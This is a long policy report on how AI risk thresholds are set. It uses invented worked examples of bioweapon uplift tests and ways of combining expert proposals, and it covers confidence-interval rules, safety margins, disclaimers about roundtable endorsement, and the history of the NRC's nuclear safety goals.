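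### One hazard, from scenario to test

The table follows one hazard through these steps. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Result in the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the scenario | A small group with no training in biology uses a publicly available model to attack a city | Expert estimates of which routes are plausible, and a value judgement about which harms to cover |
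| Place it on a severity scale | 1,000 deaths | An expert estimate, and a value judgement about what counts as severe |
| Set a tolerable probability | The model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of such an attack | A value judgement |
| Find the capability that would exceed it | The model more than triples the group's chance of success | Expert estimates and arithmetic |
| Choose a test | With the model's help, more than 12% of novices complete the production stage, compared with 4% without it | Measurement, and expert judgement about how closely the test resembles a real attempt |

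Suppose the experts think that one such group makes a serious attempt every 20 years, and that without AI it would succeed one time in 1,000. The yearly probability of a successful attack is then 1 in 20,000. Adding the tolerable increase of 1 in 10,000 brings it to 3 in 20,000, so the group's chance of success can at most triple, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

To find something testable, the experts split the attack into stages. They put the chance of success at 50% for planning, 10% for obtaining materials, 4% for producing the agent and 50% for releasing it, which multiply to one in 1,000. Perfect help with planning would only double the group's chance, which is within the limit. But raising success at the production stage from 4% to 12% would triple it and reach the limit. Evaluators could test for this by asking untrained volunteers to produce a harmless substitute, some with the model and some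 without it. By a standard calculation, they would need about 180 volunteers in each arm of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 12%.

The 12% limit for production depends heavily on estimates that no test of the model can check. If the model also led twice as many groups to try, the limit would fall to 6%. Governments are better placed than developers to estimate the number of attempts, so a panel of AI engineers could run an excellent study and still compare the result with the wrong limit.

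The estimate also depends on how the experts divide the attack into stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of each stage on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, since a group that gets that far is probably more skilled than average. It also allows for alternative routes. If there are two independent ways of obtaining the materials, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%, which makes the danger without AI nearly twice what the experts first thought.

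Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor. A company employee who wants a low total can easily give a low estimate for the whole attack, but she has less control over the total if she estimates only one stage. However, separate assessors may miss connections between stages, so somebody needs to check that they are all assuming the same attacker.

Real estimates should also be ranges. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Malcolm Murray and his co-authors ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. This gives a spread of possible risks, which supports statements such as "we are 90% confident that a model with this test score would cause over $1 billion of damage a year". The paper doesn't claim that the method works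 for slow, diffuse harms such as job losses, which several of the Berkeley thresholds cover.

### What exactly does the limit cover?

Two participants may both write "1 in 10,000" when one means the risk from a single model and the other means the risk from all models together. If 20 models each added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability, the total would be about 1 in 500.

Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators handled a similar problem with rocket launches. They used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. When they replaced these limits with one for the combined risk, they set it at 100 in a million, close to the old total. If they had kept the limit at 30 in a million, they would have made the rule three times as strict, perhaps without meaning to.

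The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's business cycle but could leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop. The participants must also decide what to compare the model with, and Koessler and colleagues want them to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A claim that the model triples the danger is also hard to judge without knowing the starting level, such as 1 in 20,000 a year.

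A severity scale can also hide differences. Raman and colleagues suggest bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. These are convenient when nobody can predict the number of deaths precisely, but if the scale continues in the same way, an attack that kills 101 people falls into the same band as one that kills 1,000. A single yearly limit for that band would allow almost ten times as many expected deaths at the top as at the bottom.

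### Does the method work for real models?

Developers have mostly skipped the first step. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could lead to a disaster, but not how likely this was. This can make a threshold too strict if attackers are rare or defences are good. More recently, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers. The developer's framework referred to "severe public safety risks" without specifying how many deaths or what probability the company would accept.

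Anterola and colleagues tried to do better for cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world $500 billion a year without AI. For several types of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. They concluded that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To bring this below $1 billion, the damage figure in California's Senate Bill 53, safeguards would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of the public level.

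These figures are rough. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The $68 billion also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from phishing and other common attacks, which defensive AI may counter well, though removing all of these would still leave about $18 billion. The comparison with the Californian law is also loose, because the law concerns damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion is the yearly total of many mostly small ones. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all this and treat the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

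They did not use the calculation to set their lowest threshold, which requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. They chose this point because no model released before 2026 had done so, and they would keep it even if the damage figures changed. This makes the threshold easier to defend against critics of the figures, but it also means that nobody has shown how much risk they accept by setting the threshold there.

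For biological weapons, they found no defensible threshold. Researchers can check cyber estimates against breach reports, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to check biological estimates against. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, while the main obstacles are physical or depend on practical laboratory skill. No published study has given stage-by-stage estimates that several companies accept. Experts mostly cannot supply the inputs at present, so the biological example above shows only how the arithmetic would work.

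Given such gaps, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might keep a threshold that looks too lenient given the estimates, because the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate that would delay its product, so it should at least have to publish that reason.

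### Five participants and four possible limits

So far the tolerable probability has been a single number, but a roundtable will rarely produce one. Suppose five participants propose limits on the yearly probability of the attack in the example. One proposes 1 in 1,000, two propose 1 in 10,000, one proposes 1 in 100,000 and one proposes 1 in 1,000,000.

Participants may agree on every fact and still disagree about where to set a limit, like the two advisers who disagreed about releasing a model that would speed up vaccine research. Koessler and colleagues identify three choices that people must make when setting a limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to consider the cost of precautions, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. They add that people should consider benefits when defining a limit, even if nobody may appeal to them later when applying it. Separating these two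 steps would remove some of the confusion in the Berkeley paper about whether benefits can ever excuse an intolerable risk.

The convener can combine the five proposals into a threshold in several ways. For each, the last column of the table uses the earlier estimates to show how often novices could succeed at the production stage before the model crossed the threshold.

| Rule | Yearly limit | Success allowed at the production stage |
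|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 2.4 in 10,000 | 23% |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 12% |
| Geometric mean | About 4 in 100,000 | 7% |
| Strictest proposal | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.08% |

The median is the middle proposal. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five proposals multiplied together, which here amounts to averaging the number of zeros. A model that raised success at the production stage to 10% would be acceptable under the mean and the median but not the other two rules, even though the participants' opinions and the test result are the same.

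Each rule favours some participants. The mean depends mostly on the most lenient participant. If she proposed 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the mean would rise to about 1 in 500, while the strictest participant could barely change it. The geometric mean gives both similar influence, but a participant who proposed zero because she wanted a ban would make the threshold zero. The strictest-proposal rule gives every participant a veto. It would also be impractical here, because evaluators would need nearly a million volunteers in each group to distinguish 4.08% from 4%. They would therefore have to treat any help with production as too much.

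The median is the least affected by exaggeration, since participants at either end cannot move it by becoming more extreme. However, it depends on who is invited. If the convener had invited two more people who favoured 1 in 100,000, the median would have fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

When experts estimate a fact, researchers can test ways of combining their answers against the actual result, as they did with the coral reef predictions. They can't do this when experts judge how much risk is tolerable, because even 50 years without an attack wouldn't show that 1 in 10,000 was the right amount of danger to accept. Choosing a rule for combining answers is therefore a value judgement about whose opinion should count and how much, rather than a technical detail to leave to a statistician.

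A convener could at least ask participants to agree on the rule before anyone reveals a number, when they are less likely to know which rule would favour them. It should also publish all five proposals, because a regulator who sees only "1 in 10,000" would not know that one participant wanted a limit 100 times as strict.

The group could also use two limits, as many industries do. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, a company must reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The five participants might accept 1 in 10,000 as the upper limit and 1 in 1,000,000 as the lower one. The company would then be under continued pressure to reduce the risk, as the strictest participant wants, but that participant would not have a veto. Critics call this approach vague, and a company could easily dispute what "grossly" means.

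### What if the test result is uncertain?

Even after the group has agreed on a threshold, a study may not show clearly whether a model has crossed it. Suppose people who use a model to write attack plans score an average of 12 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people without it. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how precise the study is, runs from 4 to 20 points, so it extends to both sides of the 15-point threshold.

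Raman and colleagues describe two tests that a developer might use. The first requires the average uplift to be below the threshold, and the second requires the upper end of the interval to be below it. The model passes the first test, because 12 is less than 15, but fails the second, because 20 is more than 15. The table shows how often each test would give the wrong result in a study of this precision, under the usual statistical assumptions.

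| True uplift | Chance of passing if the average counts | Chance of passing if the upper end counts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points, so the model should fail | 40% | 1% |
| 10 points, so the model should pass | 89% | 23% |

Using the average would let through many models that are slightly too dangerous. Using the upper end would stop nearly all of these, but also most models that are 5 points below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe this choice about how cautious to be. More statistics cannot settle it, because it depends on how much worse one thinks an attack is than the loss of a useful product.

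A larger study can make this choice easier. Raman and colleagues recommend studying more people if the interval overlaps the threshold. In the example, evaluators would need about seven times as many participants to bring the upper end below 15, assuming the average stayed at 12. The upper-end test gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger study, because its model will probably fail in a small one. If only the average counts, a developer whose model has just passed has little reason to continue. The upper-end test therefore seems better for irreversible harms, if the developer can afford a study large enough for a safe model to pass.

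Readers can't always apply both tests to published results. Anterola and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores on biological protocols to 1.97 times those of the comparison group, just below the company's preset limit of 2. The company gave no confidence interval, and the sample was small. The model passes if the average counts, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would pass if the upper end of the interval counted.

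Anterola and colleagues propose a third test for their cyber threshold, which requires safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate is above zero. They chose this rule so that one lucky run would not trigger safeguards. But with the type of interval they use, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which is enough to require safeguards. Ten failures in ten attempts don't show that a model is safe either, since the same method gives an upper end of 31%. To keep one lucky run from triggering safeguards, they would have to choose and defend a minimum success rate above zero, which they were trying to avoid.

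### How large should the margin of safety be?

A margin of safety is the distance between the level people consider intolerable and the lower level at which a developer must act. If 12% success at the production stage is intolerable, the developer might have to act at 8%. The margin allows for mistakes in the estimates, abilities the evaluators failed to bring out, and progress between tests.

Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. Some regulators also tighten their limits faster than the number of possible deaths grows. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the regulator cared only about the expected number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 100 times as strict, or 1 in 10 million. The actual limit is 1 in 1 billion.

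A safety margin can also become much larger than anyone intended. Suppose one expert doubles her estimate of the number of attacks to be safe, another doubles the estimate for production, and the convener halves the limit that the group preferred. The resulting limit is about eight times as strict as their real opinions support, and a company could fairly complain that nobody had argued for it. Experts should give their best estimates and ranges, and the group should then openly add a single margin.

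A developer's threshold isn't necessarily cautious just because the developer acts at 8% instead of 12%. If the 12% came from the mean of the five proposals and an optimistic estimate of attempts, the margin might not even make up for those choices.

### The Paris session on numerical limits

The OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) held a session in Paris on 7 February 2025, where participants discussed whether AI could have numerical limits at all. According to the OECD's programme, the first panel debated the case for and against thresholds, and the second discussed how to set them.

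The organisers' summary gives aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours as its example of a precise limit. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. A fleet flying 30 million hours a year would have one such failure roughly every 33 years on average, so a regulator could eventually notice if the true rate were much higher.

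Participants objected that AI has no comparable data. Frontier systems are new by definition and keep changing, and there have been few incidents to study. The systems also have so many uses that it is hard to estimate all their risks. An aircraft's risk can be stated per flight-hour because flights are broadly alike, but the risk of an hour's conversation with an AI model depends on whether the user asks about a recipe or a nerve agent.

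Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed limits for it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for a long record of accidents before discussing limits for AI. Nuclear engineers also commonly use expert estimates where they lack data, as the methods described above do. But the reply doesn't show that early estimates were accurate, and it doesn't address the fact that AI has many uses while a power reactor has one main purpose. It is a better argument for provisional limits in a few well-defined scenarios than for a single number for AI as a whole.

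Participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence differs. Cybercrime is well established, for example, while the risks from autonomous AI are newer. Later work by Anterola and colleagues supports this, as they could at least attempt the arithmetic for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. Some participants found it hard to translate between limits on risk and limits on capability, and the summary attributes the variety of existing approaches partly to uncertainty about how to do this. The Berkeley centre's later study, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argues that thresholds become more specific when they combine several factors, such as a model's abilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. Combining these factors would make capability thresholds reflect risk more closely, but evaluators would have more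 to measure.

Participants warned about groupthink in choosing which risks to consider. Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover the same three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. This overlap may reflect good evidence, but companies can also copy one another's frameworks. Participants wanted these thresholds reassessed regularly against a broad range of possible harms. Combining estimates more carefully would not add a scenario that everyone had left out.

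Finally, participants warned that probabilities can hide value judgements. The 12% in the invented example would have been 7% if the convener had used the geometric mean, and a different figure if the participants had counted all models together or added a margin of safety. Readers can't see those choices in the number alone, which looks like a laboratory result. The remedy is to publish the choices beside it, so that someone who accepts the science can still object to the amount of danger.

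## Does taking part mean endorsing the recommendations?

Taking part usually does not mean endorsing the recommendations. A report on thresholds may name people who wrote it, people who commented on a draft, and people who attended for an afternoon and disagreed with most of what they heard. Conveners normally add a disclaimer that attendance does not imply agreement. This lets officials, company employees and critics take part, but readers often cannot tell which recommendations anyone supported.

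Signing a public call implies more endorsement than taking part in a roundtable. People sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign for international limits that The Future Society helped to launch, by completing a form "to endorse the call". The organisers check each submission before they publish it. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch in September 2025, according to the campaign's press release, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90.

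### What may a reader infer from a name?

| Kind of association | Example | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed attendance | The 76 experts at the Athens session | People of the kinds described were in the room |
| Named attendance | The 32 named participants at Berkeley | This person came to at least one meeting |
| Thanks for comments | Anyone whom authors thank for reading a draft | This person read some version and responded, perhaps critically |
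| Co-authorship | The five authors of the final Berkeley paper | This person approved the final text and answers for it |
| Signature | Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines | This person or organisation agrees with the signed text |
| Commitment to act | The companies that made the Seoul commitments | This organisation promised to do something, and others can check whether it did |

*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a guide from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the text, approved the final version and agreed to answer for its accuracy. These criteria help to explain a change at Berkeley, where Anthony Barrett was the first-named author of the draft but only a participant in the final paper. Under the medical rules, someone who helped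 to write a draft but did not approve the final version could not remain an author, whatever the reason. The change doesn't show that Barrett objected to anything. He may have been busy with other work, and the final paper refers readers to a 2025 publication by Barrett and colleagues on managing AI risks.

Both individuals and organisations can sign the Global Call, so it matters who is signing. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals, and neither company appears among the signatory organisations. Both signatories presumably want international red lines, but their employers may not. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, did sign as an organisation, and its founder is also listed in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. Z.ai had already made the Seoul commitments. By signing the Global Call, it asked governments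 to act, whereas in Seoul it promised to publish its own thresholds, so it can break only the Seoul promise.

A signature also covers only the signed text. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines on its website, such as a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves without human permission. But it warns that these may not reflect every signatory's views, and that it does not focus on endorsing specific red lines. The call itself is a few paragraphs long and contains no numerical limit. This probably helped it attract signatures, since two people whose preferred biological thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000 could both sign.

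Some advisory bodies fall between authorship and signature. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) describes itself as a "majority consensus" in which "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The body's 39 members, from 33 countries, affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous"). Readers can fairly assume that a member accepts most of the report, but they can't tell whether she accepts a particular point.

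Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN may each nominate an adviser to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UK government says that these advisers "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". But under the procedures it published for the first report, the chair has the final decision on the wording, so an adviser could end up promoting a sentence she had argued against. The procedures reduce this problem by allowing the report to note dissenting views.

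### How conveners word their disclaimers

Raman and colleagues write that the Berkeley participants "do not necessarily endorse the recommendations or considerations included here". This would be true whether all 32 supported every threshold or none did. The participant list combines the two meetings, so it doesn't show who attended which. Someone who came only in November, before the first draft appeared, may never have discussed the thresholds for discrimination and job losses that the authors added later.

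On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing, held a closed workshop in Singapore. Over 20 researchers and professionals from more than six countries met under the Chatham House Rule, and the published summary names none of them. It describes its contents as "some common views" and warns readers not to assume that the participants agree with all of it. This wording is slightly more informative than Berkeley's because it implies that participants shared at least some of the views, though it doesn't identify which ones.

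The Singapore summary recommends that AI companies and bodies that assess risk develop clear thresholds for stronger safeguards, based on literature reviews and consultation with experts and government authorities. It doesn't attribute this recommendation to anyone, though it attributes a proposal for early warning systems to "some participants". Everyone may have supported the recommendation on thresholds, or the drafter may have left out the attribution.

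The Future Society is a little more specific about Athens, saying that the red lines "do not represent full consensus" but "gathered notable support". In a session of 76 people, that could mean 10 supporters or 60. It calls a system of licensed private inspectors "one proposal discussed by participants", but later in the same paragraph reports that "participants agreed" the system could give companies an incentive to meet higher standards. A participant could agree with that and still oppose the system, for example because inspectors who compete for companies' business may become lenient.

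The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), which advises a forum of Asia-Pacific governments, was much more open about names. It held a two-day seminar in California in September 2024, also under the Chatham House Rule, but its *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI* lists about 70 people with their employers, presumably with their permission. They include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The list also gives the employers of three people who attended the Berkeley meetings a few months later.

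PECC adds that "it should not be assumed they support any specific policy idea". The warning was necessary because the organisers had drafted the ideas before the seminar and updated them after three and a half hours of roundtable discussion. A participant might have rejected an idea on the first afternoon and still found a revised version in the report.

Disclaimers can also keep readers from attributing participants' views to the convener. European Commission staff helped the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (2019) prepare a working document, but the document warns readers not to treat it as the Commission's official position. Without such a warning, companies might have read the group's opinions as a preview of European law.

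### Why separate attendance from endorsement?

If attending a roundtable meant endorsing its recommendations, an official whose ministry was drafting an AI law would need clearance for each one. Her ministry would probably not send her, or would insist on negotiating the text. A company engineer could not explain how a biological test works without seeming to accept whatever limit the group based on it.

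People who doubt the whole approach would also be unlikely to attend if the report would then count them as supporters. The discussion could lose questions like the one participants raised at the OECD meeting of November 2024, about when a threshold is the right tool at all. The people who did attend would mostly agree with one another, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

The UN body dealt with this by having its members serve in a personal capacity. That works better for a professor than for a company's policy manager, who may not feel free to contradict her employer even when speaking for herself. She is also usually invited because of her employer, so readers will notice the affiliation despite any disclaimer.

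However, if taking part does not imply endorsing the report, participants have less reason to read the draft closely and correct it.

Participants can also choose whether to be named. Schuett and colleagues made the OECD survey anonymous by default and asked participants at the end whether they wanted to be acknowledged in the write-up. Only 54 of the 166 said yes. Their names show that they took part but not how they answered, and the researchers kept individuals' demographic details private so that readers could not work out who had said what. Asking people to opt in is better than naming everyone who doesn't object, because a busy participant who ignores an email could otherwise be named without having agreed.

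### Do the disclaimers work?

A list of eminent people gives a report authority that a disclaimer may not remove. Medical journal editors seem to agree. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) advise journals to require written permission from everyone thanked in a manuscript, because an acknowledgment may imply endorsement. This advice comes from experienced editors' judgement rather than an experiment, but it seems right because people often repeat the names without the disclaimer.

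Where the disclaimer appears also matters. Raman and colleagues put theirs in the acknowledgments, while their executive summary describes the paper as "supported by several rounds of stakeholder consultations". Someone who reads only the summary will learn that experts were consulted, but not that they might disagree with the result. The convener should therefore repeat the disclaimer wherever it mentions the consultation.

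Permission to name participants is most useful if the convener asks for it after they have read the final text. A biologist who agreed in November to be named in a paper about weapons might feel differently in February, when the paper also contains a threshold for unemployment.

Companies can misuse attendance too. In Seoul, they agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in their decisions. A developer could send a policy manager to a roundtable for two hours, change nothing afterwards, and still defensibly say in its safety framework that it "developed its thresholds in dialogue with academia, civil society and government". Critics call this participation washing, which means using people's involvement to make a decision look legitimate without giving them any influence over it.

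Demands for consultation can make participation washing more tempting. Schuett and colleagues cite a large literature calling for broad participation, especially by the people most affected by the risks, who often belong to marginalised communities. If assessors reward companies for consulting such people, a company can benefit from naming a community advocate as a participant even if nobody acts on her advice. PECC warns of a related problem it calls "responsible innovation 'washing'". Most AI policies rely on evaluations to show that a system is trustworthy, but the technical methods for assessing risk are still too weak to support this.

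Participation washing is hard to detect from a list of names. A developer would provide better evidence by publishing what participants asked for, what it changed in response, and which requests it rejected and why. It would show more by publishing five requests, even if it accepted only one, than by publishing 50 names. It could still accept only the easiest request, so readers would need to see all five.

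Conveners have reasons to overstate agreement, especially if they also campaign. In its account of the Athens roundtable, The Future Society warns that the red lines lacked full consensus, but concludes that the domains participants raised "underscore growing global consensus" that some uses of AI are incompatible with human safety. Both statements could be true, since people can agree that some uses are intolerable without agreeing on any particular ban. But the views of 76 invited people are weak evidence of a global consensus.

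The Global Call's website goes further, counting Athens among six workshops where the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently", revealing "potential convergence" on what is unacceptable. But the campaign convened the workshops, so they were hardly independent of one another. The Athens participants also raised critical infrastructure and human rights, which the website's list leaves out. The campaign can use people's attendance as evidence in its favour even if they endorsed nothing.

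### A better record of support

A convener could avoid many of these problems by publishing how much support each recommendation had. Some bodies already do part of this. The AI Security Institute separates points of consensus from open questions in its report on an intergovernmental meeting about AI evaluation in San Diego. It says, for example, that attendees did not agree on how flexible the templates for evaluators' reports should be.

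The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a more formal system for a UN panel. An advisory council could change the wording of a report if two-thirds of its members agreed. It would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority, and the proposal provides for notes of dissenting opinions.

A roundtable does not need to pass or reject anything, but it could still record votes. The table shows an invented roundtable of 24 people, six from each sector. Each cell shows how many voted for, voted against and abstained. The 12% limit comes from the biological example in the previous section.

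| Recommendation | Companies | Governments | Academia | Civil society | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators should test models before release | 4–1–1 | 3–0–3 | 6–0–0 | 6–0–0 | 19–1–4 |
| Developers should restrict access if a model raises novices' success at the production stage from 4% to more than 12% | 1–4–1 | 1–0–5 | 4–1–1 | 6–0–0 | 12–5–7 |
| Developers should choose their own limits and publish them | 5–0–1 | 1–1–4 | 1–4–1 | 0–6–0 | 7–11–6 |

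The table shows that half the participants supported the 12% limit and that half of those supporters came from civil society. A conventional report might say only that the limit "gathered notable support". A regulator who thinks companies should have no say in the limit can ignore the companies' column, which leaves 11 for, one against and six abstaining.

Five of the six officials abstained on the 12% limit, perhaps because they could not speak for their governments. If the abstentions had not been recorded, a reader might have taken the officials' silence for support. Readers could easily make a similar mistake about the OECD survey's statement that thresholds should be numerical, or at least expressed as numerical ranges. A meeting report might have summarized its mildly positive average score (+0.62) as "participants broadly agreed", but 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

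If the convener wants to call a recommendation "approved", it has to decide beforehand whether abstentions count. The 12% limit has the support of 71% of those who voted for or against it, which is more than two-thirds, but only 50% of everyone present.

Votes against a threshold also need an explanation, because some people may find it too strict and others too lenient. In the example, the opponents of the 12% limit could each add a short dissent note:

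> Four company participants opposed this limit because a test with about 180 volunteers in each arm would delay every release. They would accept the limit if an AI safety institute ran the tests.

> One academic opposed this limit because she expects twice as many attempted attacks as the group assumed. She would set it at 6%.

The companies object to the burden of testing, which public money could reduce, and the academic disputes an estimate, which better intelligence might settle. Neither objection is about how much danger people should accept. A regulator who saw only that there were five votes against could not have known this.

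Participants should vote privately on the final text after the meeting. Allowing two weeks would give officials time to consult their ministries and charities time to consult their members. Participants could also sign individual recommendations, for themselves or for their organisations.

Voting has drawbacks. A participant who expects a vote may spend the meeting recruiting allies instead of asking questions, though this is less likely if the vote doesn't pass or reject anything. The numbers may also look more authoritative than they are, since a result of 19 out of 24 reflects the views of the people one convener invited, not those of the public or the profession.

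The following wording could accompany such a record, and the convener could repeat its first paragraph in the summary:

> The people named here attended the meeting and read this report before agreeing to be listed. Being listed does not mean that they or their employers support any recommendation. The convener wrote the report and is responsible for it.

Participants voted privately, as individuals, on the final text of each recommendation. The vote totals describe only this group, and a signature applies only to the recommendation beside it.

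> An organisation that cites this meeting as evidence of consultation should also say what it changed as a result.

The convener could not enforce the last paragraph, but a journalist could use it to ask a company an awkward question.

### When the numbers give people away

In the invented table, all six civil society participants supported the 12% limit, so anyone with the list of names would know how each of them voted, even though the ballot was private. This will happen often in small groups. If each member independently has an 80% chance of supporting a recommendation, all six will support it about one time in four. In a group of 19, which is a quarter of the Athens session, all the members would support it about one time in 70.

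Signatures can reveal other people's votes as well. Of the six company participants, four supported independent testing, one opposed it and one abstained. If all four supporters sign that recommendation, readers will know that the other two either opposed it or abstained. A dissent note can also identify its author if only one person at the meeting has run the kind of test it describes.

Combining sectors helps keep individual votes private. Schuett and colleagues compared the private sector with everyone else, and the convener in the example could do the same. Outside the companies, the 12% limit would then have 11 votes for, one against and six abstentions, which doesn't reveal how any individual voted. But readers would no longer see that civil society was unanimous while nearly all the officials abstained. Before publishing, the convener could check what a well-informed reader could work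 out about each named person's vote.

Leaving out names protects participants from outsiders but not from one another. At a meeting as small as the one in Singapore, participants will remember who argued for what, and a junior official may not want her counterpart from another ministry to work out how she voted. The convener could replace the counts with words defined in the report, such as "most" for more than two-thirds and "some" for less than a third. This would still be more informative than "notable support". If a sector has only two or three participants, even these words may reveal too much, so the convener should use them only for the group as a whole.

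## What turns a roundtable's recommendations into a rule?

A roundtable's recommendation becomes a rule when a body with legal power adopts it and must then use it when making decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a well-documented precedent. In 1981 it held two workshops much like today's AI roundtables, and in 1986 it adopted numerical limits on risk. In the 1990s it was still working out how to use them.

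### How did nuclear regulators arrive at a number?

US law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power since 1954, but Congress left regulators to decide how much protection is adequate. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the commissioners to consider numerical safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, covers what followed.

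| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | Recommendation to consider numerical goals | Advisory committee |
| October 1980 | First trial proposal | Advisory committee |
| April and July 1981 | Two workshops | NRC staff and invited outsiders |
| February 1982 | Draft policy for public comment | Commissioners |
| 1983 | Revised policy for a two-year trial | Commissioners |
| 1985 | Review of the trial | Senior NRC staff |
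| August 1986 | Final policy | Commissioners |

The advisory committee proposed two numbers for each risk, an upper limit above which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower target. For cancer deaths, it compared nuclear power with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours from coal killed between 10 and 200 people, and it proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity. It could have used the top of the coal range without contradicting any engineering fact, and the limit would then have been 20 times higher.

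In April 1981 the NRC invited people from industry, universities, public interest groups and elsewhere to a three-day workshop in Palo Alto. According to NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981), the organisers gave some participants consulting contracts, which is one way to pay people from small organisations for their time. The organisers also prepared detailed questions and explained that the commissioners had not yet formed a view on any proposal.

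One panel discussed numerical goals and noticed that several groups had proposed remarkably similar limits, although each had derived them from largely arbitrary criteria. Its members agreed on almost everything except how to justify the numbers. They suggested that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than other ways of generating electricity, that it should add only a small fraction to existing risks, that it should pass a cost-benefit test, or that its risk should be small enough for a consensus to accept. They doubted that another panel could settle the question and expected an "executive decision, subjected to political test".

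The panel on economics and ethics argued about values, although one member had expected everyone to hold up cards with powers of ten on them. The panel debated, for example, whether a single large accident is worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people. The advisory committee had proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. Most of the panel favoured some extra weight for large accidents. A minority objected that this would shorten more lives overall, presumably because money spent on preventing rare disasters could save more people from common accidents.

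The NRC proceedings record disagreement more precisely than most reports of AI roundtables do. The panel on numerical goals rejected a duty to keep reducing risk after a plant had met its goals. According to the proceedings, one member strongly disagreed and the participants outside the panel were divided.

A second workshop, in July, discussed a specific draft. In *Comments on the NRC Office of Policy Evaluation's Discussion Paper*, Cochran, MacLean and colleagues (1981) responded to the staff's wording the day before the workshop opened. They came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the University of Maryland, so the NRC had comments from outside the industry before the commissioners published their draft policy in February 1982.

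It is hard to say how much the workshops changed. The final policy combines two of the panel's four lines of reasoning, the comparison with other sources of electricity and the small fraction of existing risk, but the advisory committee and others had already used similar ideas. The commissioners also eventually dropped from their general goals the duty to keep reducing risk. However, their 1982 draft, which followed both workshops, still included it, and they removed it only after comments from the advisory committee, industry and the public. As at Berkeley, the workshops may have had some influence, but the sequence of events doesn't show which participants had it.

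### What do the 0.1% limits mean?

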